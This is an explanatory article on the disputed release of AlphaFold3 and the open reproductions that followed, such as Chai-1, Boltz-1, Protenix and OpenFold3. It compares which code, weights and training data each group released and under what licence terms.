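# Chai-1 and the open reproductions of AlphaFold3: code, weights and licences

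## Why was the release of AlphaFold3 disputed?

In September 2024, the company Chai Discovery released Chai-1, an AI model that predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together. It is one of several models that outside groups based on AlphaFold3, which Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs had announced that May. The two companies published a paper and opened a website, but they withheld AlphaFold3's code and its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and needs to make predictions. Hundreds of scientists protested. Some groups began writing their own versions, and each had to decide how much of its work to release.

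### What AlphaFold3 does

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and much of what it does in a cell depends on that shape. Structure prediction means computing the three-dimensional positions of a molecule's atoms from its sequence or chemical formula. The alternative is determining the structure in a laboratory, which can take about as long as a PhD and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Google's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life’s molecules* (2024). In 2020, DeepMind's earlier model, AlphaFold2, made prediction good enough that researchers could start from the computed shape for many single proteins.

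Drug researchers want to see how a protein and a drug fit together. Many drugs are small molecules, called ligands when they bind to a protein, that work by lodging in the protein and changing how it behaves. A chemist who can see which atoms touch has some idea of what to alter so that the drug binds more tightly. AlphaFold2 could not place a ligand. Older "docking" software could, but it usually needed a protein structure that somebody had already solved, and a new project may not have one. AlphaFold3 needs only the protein's sequence and the ligand's formula. Most of the work of drug discovery still remains after that. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe, quoted at the time in the trade magazine GEN, warned that a good structure does not by itself give anyone a drug, or a better chance of passing toxicity tests.

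*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler et al., 2024) describes how the model predicts the shape of molecules from their formulas. The model first splits the input into tokens, one for each amino acid or nucleotide and one for each atom of a ligand. For proteins it also uses a multiple sequence alignment (MSA), a table of related sequences from many organisms. If two positions in a protein tend to mutate together across species, they probably touch. AlphaFold3 relies on the MSA less than AlphaFold2 did, but it still does worse on proteins with few known relatives.

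The model adds information from the MSA to the pair representation, a grid with a row and a column for every token. Each cell holds 128 numbers describing how two tokens relate. A stack of 48 network blocks refines the grid, and the model then generates a structure by diffusion, a technique also used in many image generators. The network is trained to recover true atom positions from positions with random noise added. To make a prediction, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step until a structure is left. A different random start, or seed, can give a different structure, so the published results normally used the highest-confidence structure from five seeds with five samples each. The confidence scores estimate the error for each atom and each pair of tokens, and they track real accuracy fairly well.

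Diffusion models can invent tidy structure where a real protein is floppy. To counter this, DeepMind added structures predicted by an older model, AlphaFold-Multimer, to the training data. The experimental structures came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, with a training cutoff of 30 September 2021. For the main ligand test, DeepMind trained a separate copy with a cutoff two years earlier, so that the model would not be tested on structures it had already seen.

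### What counts as a release

A company can publish such a model in pieces, and a good deal of the argument over AlphaFold3 was about which pieces matter.

| Part | What an outsider can do with it | AlphaFold2 (2021) | AlphaFold3 (May 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper and pseudocode | Understand the design and, with enough effort, rebuild it | Yes | Yes |
| Web server | Get predictions one at a time, on the owner's terms | Others built them | Yes, with a daily limit |
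| Inference code | Run the model on one's own machines, given weights | Yes | No |
| Weights | Make predictions in bulk, study the model, adapt it | Yes | No |
| Training code | Produce new weights from data | No | No |
| Training data | Retrain, or check what the model has seen | Public databases | Public databases |

Each part can have its own licence. A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, allows nearly any use, including sale, as long as the user keeps the copyright notice. A non-commercial licence, such as CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, lets people use and change the material for non-commercial purposes if they credit the source and share any modified versions under the same licence. Some owners write their own terms for weights or add an acceptable use policy, which is a binding list of forbidden uses. Terms can also cover the outputs, which are the predicted structures.

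AlphaFold2 had set expectations of openness. DeepMind published its source code on GitHub. It also worked with the European Bioinformatics Institute on a free database of more than 200 million predicted structures, as MacInChem's *AlphaFold 3 is out but* (2024) recalled. Outsiders then built easier-to-use servers, ran thousands of predictions and adapted the code to design new proteins. In a project called OpenFold, Mohammed AlQuraishi's group at Columbia University wrote the training code that DeepMind had not released. The group used it to study how the system handles kinds of protein shape absent from its training data.

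### From the paper to the promise

Nature published the AlphaFold3 paper on 8 May 2024. Its supplement described the algorithms in pseudocode, which computers cannot run. Researchers could make predictions through AlphaFold Server, a free website for non-commercial work that allowed ten jobs a day. The server accepted ligands only from a fixed list, which the Fraser Lab at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) put at 20 natural metabolites and ions. Chemists could not enter new drug candidates, although prediction for drug-like molecules was one of the paper's main claims.

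The limits also made the paper hard to check. Its main ligand test has 428 protein–ligand structures, so running each one once at ten a day would have taken about six weeks, even if the server had accepted every ligand. For complexes of antibodies with their targets, the authors had picked the best prediction from 1,000 seeds per complex, which was impractical to repeat through the server.

Stephanie Wankowicz, a computational biologist at UCSF, told GEN that structural biologists were emailing one another within an hour of the release. On 14 May she, Beltrao and eight others sent Nature's editors an open letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. They objected that DeepMind had gained the standing of a peer-reviewed article while disclosing about as much as suits an announcement on a company website. They did not object to a company profiting from its inventions. Turning the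 pseudocode into working software would take months, they wrote, and without proper access to the original nobody could be sure that the copy matched it. Training costs were also moving beyond what universities could pay. More than 650 people had endorsed the letter by 16 May and more than 1,000 by the end of the month. The early signatories included staff of Moderna, Genentech and GSK, so the objections did not come only from academia.

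One of the ten authors, Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia, had been a referee for the paper. He asked for the code several times during the review and never got it. He told the editors that publishing without code would be a mistake. He told GEN that Nature then published the revised paper without letting him review it, although he had contacted the journal more than once.

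Within days, when the letter had passed 500 signatures, Max Jaderberg of Isomorphic Labs and Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind announced on X that they were working on releasing the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. The timing suggests that the protest influenced the decision. DeepMind also raised the server's limit to 20 jobs a day, and the limit had risen to 30 by the time of *A structural and functional bioinformatics study of QTY-designed retinylidene proteins*.

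Nature twice defended publishing AlphaFold3 without its code. Its editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, told Retraction Watch (*Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*) that the journal's policy allows exceptions to open code, in which case it works with authors on alternatives such as pseudocode, which referees do see. Nature then published an editorial, *AlphaFold3* (2024), subtitled "why did Nature publish it without its code?" The editors pointed out that private money pays for most of the world's research and that most of that work never reaches a peer-reviewed journal. They thought it better to bring companies in than to lose their results. Some Retraction Watch readers agreed, one arguing that Google could have kept everything secret or charged for each prediction.

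The critics answered that this set different rules for companies and academics. AlQuraishi noted that journals expect academics to share their source code, and feared that an exemption for industrial labs would lower the standard for everyone. Anshul Kundaje of Stanford University called the AlphaFold3 article an advertisement or, at best, a white paper. The editorial is fairly persuasive on why a journal might publish a company's work without making the code public, but does much less to explain why Dunbrack, a referee, was not shown the code. Referees work in confidence, so showing it to him need not have harmed DeepMind's commercial lead.

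Both sides were partly right about the pseudocode. Implementing it took months, as the letter had predicted. But Chai-1 appeared four months after the paper and other groups followed, so the published description was enough for a well-funded team to build a comparable model.

### The release of November 2024 and its terms

DeepMind released the inference code on 11 November 2024, almost exactly six months after promising it. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) reported the release in *Addendum*, a short notice added to the Nature paper on 27 November. The release did not include training code. Anyone could download the inference code and use it non-commercially under CC BY-NC-SA 4.0. Only scientists with an academic affiliation could get the weights, and only on request, according to *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, a Nature news report reposted by Human Progress.

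Google DeepMind's request form for the *AlphaFold 3* weights limits access to non-commercial organisations, including universities, non-profit institutes, and educational, journalism and government bodies. Google decides at its sole discretion and aims to answer in two or three business days. Successful applicants may share the weights only within their own organisation, and each file carries an identifier linked to the person who requested it. They may not use the weights or outputs in any commercial activity, including university research on a company's behalf. They may publish predicted structures, but the terms still apply, so a company that finds one in a journal article is not free to build on it.

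Users also may not train a similar structure predictor on AlphaFold3's outputs. This restriction handicaps anyone building a rival. DeepMind used an older model's predictions in training to stop AlphaFold3 from inventing structure, but rivals may not use AlphaFold3's predictions in the same way.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* repository now places the source code under Apache 2.0, although the request form still names the old non-commercial licence. The weights stay under separate terms, and users must get them directly from Google. A drug company may therefore run, modify and sell the AlphaFold3 software, but it has no right to the weights that make the software useful. It also may not use the server, which remains non-commercial and still offers a narrower choice of ligands. In August 2026 Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*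 reported that DeepMind had dissolved the team behind the model, while the server and the public database stayed up.

### Why DeepMind held the model back

DeepMind said that access through a server struck the right balance between enabling research and protecting commercial interests, according to the Nature report that Human Progress reposted. Isomorphic Labs was already using AlphaFold3 in its own drug programmes, and Kahn (2024) reported in *Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs reveal AI able to predict large swathes* that it had partnerships with Eli Lilly and Novartis. The later terms fit this commercial explanation well, because bans on commercial use and on training competitors protect a business but don't do anything obvious to stop a would-be poisoner. The release of AlphaFold2 may also have affected attitudes inside the company. Scientific American mentions reported friction at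 Google over a breakthrough that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had given away, and which brought prestige but little direct revenue.

The other explanation, biosecurity, came from Nature. Skipper said that the journal weighs many factors in decisions about code, including "the potential implications for biosecurity". She was describing Nature's general approach and did not say that biosecurity had settled this case. *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an opinion piece in the magazine of the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, objected that DeepMind itself had never given that reason.

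On the day of the launch, however, Griffin, Howard and colleagues (2024) concluded in DeepMind's *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* that the model could be released safely and did not materially raise the risk beyond that of other readily available structure predictors. DeepMind had consulted more than 50 experts in fields including DNA synthesis, virology and national security, and its internal safety council had reviewed the assessment. Part of the reasoning was that AlphaFold predicts the shape of a molecule the user specifies and does not design new ones. John Jumper, who led the protein structure team, told Kahn that the benefits to science far outweighed the marginal risk.

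This does not fully answer the biosecurity argument. Griffin and colleagues were judging the release of the server, where DeepMind could screen requests and planned to try some narrow screening. Nobody can screen requests to a model that runs on someone else's computer, so the weights could be unsafe to release even if the server was safe. Still, within about a week of the launch, DeepMind promised the weights to academics, which is hard to reconcile with serious worry about misuse.

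In July 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) and Isomorphic Labs set out a joint programme on "bioresilience", which includes work to prevent misuse of their models. According to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats*, Helen King, DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said that the company would not launch a model that was reaching a critical capability level without suitable safeguards, and that it had not reached that point. AI News' *Examining Google DeepMind AI bioresilience push* (2026) raises concerns about combining a general model such as Gemini with specialised biology models. If that is where the danger lies, restricting AlphaFold3's weights can reduce it only a little, because comparable models are now free to download.

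## On what terms was Chai-1 released, and how did they change?

Joshua Meier, who had worked at OpenAI and Facebook's AI lab, founded Chai Discovery in 2024 with Jack Dent, formerly of the payments company Stripe, and the AI researchers Matthew McPartlon and Jacques Boitreaud, according to MedTech Spectrum's *Chai Discovery Announces $70 million Series A to Transform Molecular Design*. The company named OpenAI among the lead investors in a funding round of about $30 million in *Announcing our first fundraise* (2024), published the day it released Chai-1.

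### How Chai-1 differs from AlphaFold3

Chai-1 handles the same kinds of molecules as AlphaFold3 and follows the same basic design. Its main addition is a protein language model, a network trained on millions of protein sequences, usually by predicting hidden amino acids. Predicting them well requires learning much of what an MSA would show about which amino acids occur together. For each amino acid in a new protein, the language model produces a list of numbers called an embedding. Chai-1 uses embeddings from ESM, a family of language models that began at Facebook's AI lab, so it can predict a structure from a single sequence without searching for related proteins.

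Chai claimed in its preprint, *Chai-1* (2024), that the model keeps most of its performance in this mode. One early user wrote in the blog post *Chai-1 on Modal* that they expected embeddings to work better than MSAs on binding sites unlike any already known, but had not yet tested this. The downloadable package uses embeddings alone by default, though Chai Discovery recommends adding MSAs for the best results in its model card, *Chai-1*. The example script for adding them sends the sequence to a separate MSA server, so a user with a confidential protein may have to accept some loss of accuracy or set up a private search.

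The other addition is optional restraints, which are experimental facts that the user gives the model along with the sequence. For example, a chemist can link nearby parts of two proteins and identify the linked parts by mass spectrometry, which shows that two particular amino acids must be within a certain distance of each other. Other experiments show which patch of a target an antibody binds, known as the epitope, or which amino acids line the pocket where a drug sits. Chai Discovery's *Introducing Chai-1* (2024) reported that a handful of such contacts doubled the model's accuracy on antibodies bound to their targets. MSAs are less useful for these complexes because an antibody and its target have no long shared evolutionary history.

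### Two channels, two sets of terms

Chai released Chai-1 on 9 September 2024 as a free web server open to anyone and as downloadable weights and inference code. Chai explicitly allowed commercial drug discovery on the server, which Google did not allow on AlphaFold Server. People could use the downloaded weights and code only for non-commercial purposes.

Chai has since edited its announcement to say that the weights and code are under Apache 2.0, but the page still carries the September date, so a reader today could easily conclude that they always were. A day after the release, boboviz (2024), a member of the Rosetta@home message board, posted the original wording in *Chai-1*, which offered the download "for non-commercial use". The preprint's abstract still has the same restriction, and McKay, in *Chai Discovery Releases Powerful New Open AI Model for Molecular Structure Prediction*,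 described the two channels in the same way.

### The acceptable use policy

Chai Discovery (2024) set out the detailed restrictions in an acceptable use policy dated 5 September, four days before the release. Both the download licence (the Chai Discovery Community License Agreement) and the web server's terms required users to follow it. The policy applied to the model, its outputs and anything derived from either. Chai could amend it for existing users with 30 days' notice, so a lab starting a long project could not count on the terms staying the same.

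The first clause barred anyone from using the model or its outputs to train or improve a machine-learning model with more than 10,000 parameters, or any technology for predicting protein structures or designing proteins, drugs or enzymes. A single network layer that turns 128 numbers into another 128 has 16,384 weights, so a biologist could have fitted a simple statistical model to Chai-1's predictions but hardly any useful neural network. Chai's ban was much wider than the one in Google's later terms for AlphaFold3, which forbid training similar structure predictors. Chai's clause also covered using outputs to "otherwise influence" the performance of prediction or design technology. Protein designers often run a structure predictor to check whether a new sequence will fold as planned, and on a strict reading the clause ruled out using Chai-1 for this.

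The second clause was headed "Attribution" but contained some of the most important restrictions. Anyone who published a predicted structure had to attach a notice that the policy applied to it and pass on further restrictions that depended on the publication channel.

The terms for the downloaded model barred any commercial use, including work on a company's behalf, and any use in a service for third parties, even a free one. They also barred drug discovery at every stage from choosing a target to refining a promising compound, even in non-commercial research. An academic group looking for a malaria drug with public money therefore could not use the download, though a pharmaceutical company could use the server for the same purpose.

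Server users faced two different restrictions. They could not use outputs to benchmark Chai's service or compare it with any other technology, and they could not give an output to any other AI model, tool "or other technology for any purpose". Taken literally, the second restriction would stop a chemist from opening the structure in a molecular viewer. Chai almost certainly did not mean this, but a company's lawyers have to go by the wording. Even read generously, the terms would stop a company from taking the obvious next step of passing a predicted complex to an AI program that estimates how tightly the drug binds. Commercial drug discovery on the server was free, but a company could do much less with the results than the announcement suggested.

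The third clause banned deception, including misrepresenting one's relationship with Chai, presenting outputs as human work and making misleading claims about what the model could do. It also banned using the model for decisions affecting people's rights. The fourth clause banned illegal and malicious use, such as getting around safety filters, giving instructions for making illegal goods or violating someone's privacy. Under both clauses, Chai alone decided what counted as a violation.

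Much of this would apply equally well to a chatbot. The policy does not name biological weapons, toxins or dangerous pathogens, which are the main worry about the misuse of biological models. Its ban on illegal use still covers building a biological weapon, since that is a crime in most countries. The stated penalty was losing the right to use the model, which would deter few people who were willing to commit that crime and already had the weights on their own computers.

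### An example: a lab and its company partner

Suppose that a university lab studies an enzyme that a parasite needs to survive, and that a drug company later joins the project. Under the terms of September 2024, the partners' options would have looked like this:

| What they want to do | With the downloaded model | With the web server |
|---|---|---|
| The lab predicts the enzyme's structure and publishes it | Yes, with the notice attached | Yes, with the notice attached |
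| The lab, still on its own, looks for a compound that blocks the enzyme | No, this is drug discovery | Yes |
| The company asks the lab to model an unpublished compound | No, this is also commercial use | Yes, but Chai's server receives the formula |
| The partners give the predicted complex to another AI program, which ranks similar compounds | No | No |
| The lab tests whether another model does better on the enzyme | The policy does not forbid it | No |

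The company would probably have been unwilling to send its compound to the server. Firms keep the formulas of compounds they have not yet patented secret, and *Chai-1 on Modal* assumes that no commercially sensitive project would have used a service that required disclosure to an outsider. Naughton (2024), a scientist in industry, made the same complaint about the servers for several similar models in *The ABCs of Alphafold 3, Boltz and Chai-1*, and considered them fine for a quick trial but useless for proprietary work or for more than a few structures.

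The lab also could not simply hand its new partner any structures it had already made with the downloaded model, because those stayed under the non-commercial terms. Naughton pointed out that academics often start collaborations with companies or later decide to commercialise their work. For them, a licence that is harmless at the start of a project can become a serious obstacle halfway through.

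### The change to Apache 2.0

Chai later put the weights and inference code under Apache 2.0, which has no list of forbidden uses. This freed downloaders from the bans on commercial use, hosted services, drug discovery and training other models, and from the policy's ban on malicious use. Apache 2.0 also gives them an express licence to any patents the contributors hold on the code, which the MIT licence does not.

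The change almost certainly came in the second half of November 2024. On 11 November, the day DeepMind released AlphaFold3's code, Nature's news report still listed Chai's model among those not licensed for commercial drug discovery, according to a summary by Best of AI. By 28 November the hosting company Neurosnap was offering Chai-1 to commercial customers, as described in *Introducing Chai-1* (Gharaie Amirabadi, 2024). The first licence had barred such services, so the new one must have been in place by then unless Neurosnap had a private agreement. Two days later Naughton listed both the code and the weights as Apache 2.0.

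Between those dates, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released Boltz-1, a rival model that companies could use freely. Its preprint identifier is dated 19 November. In its release statement, *Boltz 1*, the MIT Jameel Clinic called the model the first fully commercially available open-source model to reach AlphaFold3's accuracy, and described Chai-1 as "closed-sourced but publicly available". Chai's change seems to have come afterwards. Another hosting company, Tamarind Bio, announced in *Chai-1r, AlphaFold3 Level Performance* that it would provide an updated version, Chai-1r, for unrestricted commercial use. The announcement included a comparison with Boltz, so Boltz-1 must already have been out.

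In the edited announcement, Chai explains its openness in general terms, saying it believes "the entire ecosystem benefits" when it builds in partnership with researchers and industry. But that sentence may already have been there in September, when the terms were much stricter, so it does little to explain why Chai changed them in November.

*Chai-1 on Modal* explains the change more specifically, saying that Boltz-1's permissive licence attracted a lot of interest, which seems to have spurred Chai to follow. This is quite plausible, because Chai had much less to gain by restricting its model once companies could run a comparable one on their own machines for free. The order of events fits too. Boltz-1 came out between the last sign of the old terms and the first sign of the new ones, which are at most about two and a half weeks apart.

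The dates don't prove that Chai would have kept its restrictions without Boltz-1. Nature's report also said that OpenFold3, a fully open model from AlQuraishi's group, was expected by the end of the year, so Chai could already anticipate free competition. The release of AlphaFold3's code that month gave academics another reason to use a different model. Chai may also have planned all along to open the model after a few months. Boltz-1 probably affected the timing, but only people inside the company could say whether it changed the decision.

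### What stayed closed

Chai had released what people needed to run Chai-1, but not its training code, so Tamarind Bio overstated the release when it announced that the model was "Now Completely Open Source".

Chai Discovery also held back the readable definition of the network. Developers normally describe a network layer by layer in code that other programmers can read and change, and then load the weights into it. Chai's package instead loads precompiled files that combine the layers and weights in a form that a computer can run but a person cannot easily edit. Chai Discovery's *Upload trunk.pt* (2024) added one of these, a 633-megabyte file, to the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 30 November. The file is named after the trunk, the part of the network that processes the input before diffusion begins. Naughton noticed the omission only because Chai-1 had about 10,000 lines of Python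 code and Boltz-1 had about 17,000.

Apache 2.0 lets people modify whatever the owner releases, but it does not oblige the owner to supply the source code behind a compiled file. A drug company can therefore run Chai-1 on confidential compounds, change the number of diffusion steps and sell the results. But to train the model further on its own unpublished structures, it first has to reconstruct the network and write the training software.

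Most users will never retrain a model, so the missing code matters little to them, as Naughton acknowledged. It matters more to people who improve the tools that everyone else uses. Naughton estimated that, given the code and data, a final training run for a model of this kind costs around $100,000. That excludes earlier experiments, but a drug company and some universities could afford it, so the missing code can be a bigger obstacle than the computing cost.

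The developers of ChimeraX, a widely used program for viewing molecules, had to choose which of the new models to support. Goddard, in *Should ChimeraX structure prediction focus on Boltz-1, Chai-1, AlphaFold 3, ...?*, noted that Chai-1 had open-source inference but only Boltz-1 seemed to be fully open, including its training data. He suggested switching to Boltz-1 for that reason, and then built a tool for it. Goddard (2025) told his group in *Work in progress March 13* that the lack of training code for Chai-1 and AlphaFold3 prevents other researchers from improving the method. Boltz-1 also had the advantage of running on Mac and Windows computers, while Chai's package requires Linux and an Nvidia graphics processor.

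### Chai-2 and Chai-3

Chai has kept much tighter control of its later models, which design new molecules as well as predicting structures. In June 2025 Chai Discovery announced Chai-2, which designs antibodies for a target and epitope the user chooses. The company said that close to 20% of the designs it tested in the laboratory worked, and offered early access to "select partners". It gave no safety reason for the limit. Restricting access makes commercial sense, because a new antibody can itself become a drug, while a predicted structure only helps someone look for one.

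Under an agreement announced through Business Wire in June 2026, selected smaller companies in TuneLab, a programme run by the drug maker Eli Lilly, can use Chai's miniprotein design software in a free trial. They can generate candidates on the computer, but they need a paid or otherwise negotiated "deployment license" to take them into further preclinical optimisation or testing. Chai also supplies its newest model, Chai-3, to Pfizer through a collaboration.

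Investors do not seem to have minded that Chai gave its first model away. When Chai-1 came out, the company was six months old and worth $150 million (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI, Thrive Capital Back AI Drug Discovery Startup*, 2024). By July 2026, its valuation had reached $3.8 billion (Dotson, *Chai Discovery nabs $400M Series C as AI-designed antibodies reach Big Pharma*, 2026).

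## Who else rebuilt AlphaFold3, and what did each group release?

Chai Discovery was one of four groups that released a working reproduction of AlphaFold3 in 2024. Baidu, the Chinese search company, published HelixFold3 in August, a month before Chai-1. In November, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released Protenix, and a team at MIT released Boltz-1. A consortium led from Columbia University released OpenFold3 in October 2025. None of the five groups had DeepMind's weights, so each had to train its own model from the published description.

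### What it takes to rebuild the model

The AlphaFold3 paper supplied the design, but following it exactly was not always wise. Neural networks normally add each layer's result to that layer's input, which makes a deep network easier to train. AlphaFold3's pseudocode omits this addition in part of the diffusion network. The MIT Jameel Clinic team put it back, and noted in its technical report that some of its departures from the pseudocode may correct reporting mistakes in the paper. The paper also omitted other details. Woody Sherman, who chairs OpenFold's executive committee, complained in Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* that nobody had specified some technical settings.

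The experimental structures are free to download, but they need a lot of cleaning. Jeremy Wohlwend, one of Boltz-1's two lead developers, told the MIT Jameel Clinic that databases such as the Protein Data Bank "are built for biologists" and are poorly suited to model training in their raw form. Some entries show two ligands in the same place, perhaps as alternatives, and a model trained on them may learn that molecules can overlap. A team also needs an MSA for every protein chain and, usually, a large set of predicted structures to add to the experimental ones.

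Naughton estimated from figures in the Chai-1 and Protenix papers that a final training run would cost about $100,000. The MIT team developed Boltz-1 in four months, according to MIT News' *MIT researchers introduce Boltz-1, a fully open-source model for predicting biomolecular structures*, and had the resources to train the full-size model only once. In Latent Space's *Beyond AlphaFold*, its developers said they did most of the run on a shared US Department of Energy cluster, where they would train for two days and then wait a week in the queue. Whenever they found a bug, they stopped, fixed it and resumed from the same point. Genesis Therapeutics, a drug discovery company, lent them the computers to finish.

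The MIT team saved money mainly by training Boltz-1 for less time. Boltz-1 trained for 68,000 steps of 128 examples each, or about 8.7 million examples in total. AlphaFold3 trained for nearly 150,000 steps of 256, or about 38 million, and needed roughly four times the computing time. The team also trained on smaller pieces of each structure than it would have liked, and suspects that this contributed to Boltz-1 sometimes placing whole protein chains on top of one another.

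The $100,000 leaves out salaries, failed experiments and, above all, data preparation. OpenFold3 gives some idea of how much data preparation can add. Its business development manager estimated that the project had used about $17 million of donated computing, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who leads the project, put the cost of the dataset alone at around $15 million. DeepMind had trained AlphaFold3 on tens of millions of AlphaFold2's predictions but didn't publish them, so OpenFold had to compute its own set of more than 13 million structures. Boltz-1 used only about 270,000 predicted structures, which the MIT team took from OpenFold's earlier reproduction of AlphaFold2.

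The two figures are compatible because a group that can reuse another group's data and code may pay only for a training run, while one that starts from the paper and wants to match DeepMind's data has to spend millions. The first groups to publish their data therefore made it much cheaper for later groups to build a model.

The start-up Ligo Biosciences published a partial implementation. The MIT team credits Ligo with independently finding one of the same improvements to the design. By the end of November 2024, Naughton thought Ligo might have stopped work. Another version, by the programmer known as lucidrains, was also unfinished but still being developed.

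### HelixFold3 and Protenix

Baidu's PaddleHelix team had already built several protein models, including its own version of AlphaFold2. In August 2024 it released HelixFold3's inference code and weights on GitHub, but not the training code. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call the release open source in *Technical Report of HelixFold3 for Biomolecular Structure Prediction*, but restrict it to non-commercial use. Naughton lists the code and weights under CC BY-NC-SA 4.0.

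Baidu released an improved version, HelixFold3.1, in December 2024, but only through its web server and an API. It promotes this paid service to companies as well as researchers, since the service can run tens of thousands of predictions on Baidu's cloud. The downloadable model was still the August version. HelixFold3 gave academics a usable model while AlphaFold3's weights were unavailable, and it also introduced users to Baidu's commercial service.

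In November 2024, Naughton listed the code and weights of ByteDance's Protenix under the same non-commercial licence as HelixFold3's. By September 2025, the software index Ecosyste.ms listed the repository under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use, with ByteDance's description of it as "a trainable PyTorch reproduction of AlphaFold 3". OneScience, a collection of scientific AI software that includes Protenix, provides scripts for training the model from scratch and for fine-tuning it on new data.

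Later versions of Protenix have kept the permissive licence. ByteDance released Protenix-v1 on 5 February 2026, according to the directory There's An AI For That. This version can use templates, which are known structures of related proteins, and MSAs for RNA as well as for proteins. The software company Apheris says ByteDance published it in two forms. One keeps an old training cutoff so that researchers can compare it fairly with AlphaFold3, and the other was trained on newer structures for practical use. Protenix-v2, also under Apache 2.0, was out by 9 April, when HubLens' *Protenix* (2026) described it.

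The developers of *Protenij*, a small project, converted Protenix's weights, including those of v2, to work with a different programming framework and put the converted files online for anyone to download. Protenix's licence let them do this without ByteDance's permission, but Google's terms for AlphaFold3 would not have allowed the same with its weights.

### Boltz-1 and its claim to be first

Jeremy Wohlwend and Gabriele Corso, both graduate students at MIT, led the work on Boltz-1 with Saro Passaro and the professors Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola. They released the inference code, training code, weights and training data under the MIT licence. MIT CSAIL's *Boltz-1 Training Data* lists the cleaned-up experimental structures, the MSAs in raw and processed form, and a file used to handle symmetrical molecules during training.

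On the first day, Boltz's release lacked the full data-processing pipeline and the confidence model, both listed as "coming very soon" in the original instructions. The confidence model was still in training, so early users could generate five candidate structures but had no score for judging which to trust.

The Boltz-1 team's claim to be first, made in MIT Jameel Clinic's release announcement, *Introducing Boltz-1*, depends on the words "fully commercially available". HelixFold3 and Chai-1 had come out earlier, and Protenix was out by the end of the same month, but the downloads for all three had non-commercial licences. The claim seems fair if Boltz-1 was about as accurate as AlphaFold3.

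The MIT team was less fair in its announcement when it called Chai-1 the first "closed-sourced" replication open to the public. HelixFold3 was earlier and fits that description about as well. The word is also surprising for a model that anyone could download, though the team had some reason to use it. Open-source software is normally free to use for any purpose and comes with source code that people can change, and Chai-1 met neither condition at the time. The technical report's description of Chai-1's terms as "an exclusive commercial license" is more confusing, because the licence for the download barred commercial use. Perhaps the authors meant that Chai had kept the commercial rights for itself.

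Even Boltz-1's original training run, with all the repairs made along the way, can no longer be reproduced, its developers told Latent Space. An outsider with the code and data can train a similar model and study how it learns, but will not get the same weights.

In June 2025 the Boltz team released Boltz-2, which also estimates how tightly a small molecule binds to a protein. Chemists care about this at least as much as the structure, because a compound can fit a pocket and still bind too weakly to work as a drug. The team releases the code and weights of both Boltz-1 and Boltz-2 under the MIT licence and explicitly allows commercial use.

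### OpenFold3 and the companies that paid for it

AlQuraishi's lab built OpenFold3 with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and Martin Steinegger's lab at Seoul National University. The OpenFold Consortium released a preview on 28 October 2025, about ten months later than expected. The weights were under Apache 2.0, and users got them automatically after filling in a short form, according to the consortium's *OpenFold3-preview*. The training data and training instructions were still on the project's to-do list. On 13 March 2026 the consortium published the data, along with updated weights, training and inference code, and the scripts it had used to test the model.

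Drug companies helped pay for this because, according to Understanding AI, they did not want to depend on Google. The $17 million split among 37 contributors is about $460,000 each, which is less than the cost of licensing a model from a supplier such as Isomorphic Labs. Members also get early access and a vote on research priorities. They would probably prefer to keep the model to themselves, but the academics who build it want it to be open.

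OpenFold3's permissive licence lets companies keep their improvements private. Only about 2% of the public structures used in training contain a drug-like molecule, whereas drug companies have thousands of such structures in their own archives. Science News describes how five companies are using theirs to improve OpenFold3. Each trains a copy of the model on 4,000 to 8,000 of its own structures, which never leave the company. Apheris then merges the copies into one model and sends it back for another round. Only the participants get the result, so academic labs will not be able to download it.

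### What users may do with each model

The table compares the six models. "Public sources" means that the raw structures are freely available but the group did not publish its prepared dataset.

| Model | Inference code | Weights | Training code | Training data | Commercial use at release | Commercial use now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold3 (May 2024) | Since November 2024 | On request, for non-commercial organisations | No | Public sources | No | Code only, not the weights or server |
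| HelixFold3 (August 2024) | Yes | Yes | No | Public sources | No | Not the download, on the terms of December 2024; Baidu's online service, yes |
| Chai-1 (September 2024) | Yes, partly compiled | Yes | No | Public sources | Web server only | Yes, Apache 2.0 |
| Protenix (November 2024) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Prepared set for use with the training scripts | No | Yes, Apache 2.0 |
| Boltz-1 (November 2024) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, MIT licence | Yes, MIT licence |
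| OpenFold3 (October 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Since March 2026 | Yes, Apache 2.0 | Yes, Apache 2.0 |

For a company that only wants to run predictions, the last four rows are now much alike.

In *Blitz* (October 2026), Mathew, Kumara and colleagues set out to make AlphaFold3 and Boltz-2 faster. Both models normally remove noise from a structure in about 200 steps. The researchers started from each model's weights and trained a copy to do this in eight steps, using the original as a teacher. They used the same method for both models, but the models' licences don't let them share the two copies in the same way.

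Mathew and colleagues plan to release the weights of the faster Boltz-2 openly, along with the code for training and running it. They will not release the weights they derived from AlphaFold3, although that version scored higher on their main benchmark. Drug companies can't get that version, and other academics who want it must apply to Google for the original weights and then repeat the training, which Mathew's group ran on 32 high-end graphics processors.

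### The newer open models

OpenBind, a British project collecting data on how drugs bind to proteins, released OpenBind-0 in August 2026 (Colbert, 2026, *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*). The model would have been much harder to make without the earlier releases. Its developers based it on OpenFold3 and followed Boltz and Protenix in steering atoms towards chemically possible positions while the model removes noise. They published the code, weights, data and training recipes under Apache 2.0, together with 717 new structures of proteins with bound ligands that other groups can use to test their models.

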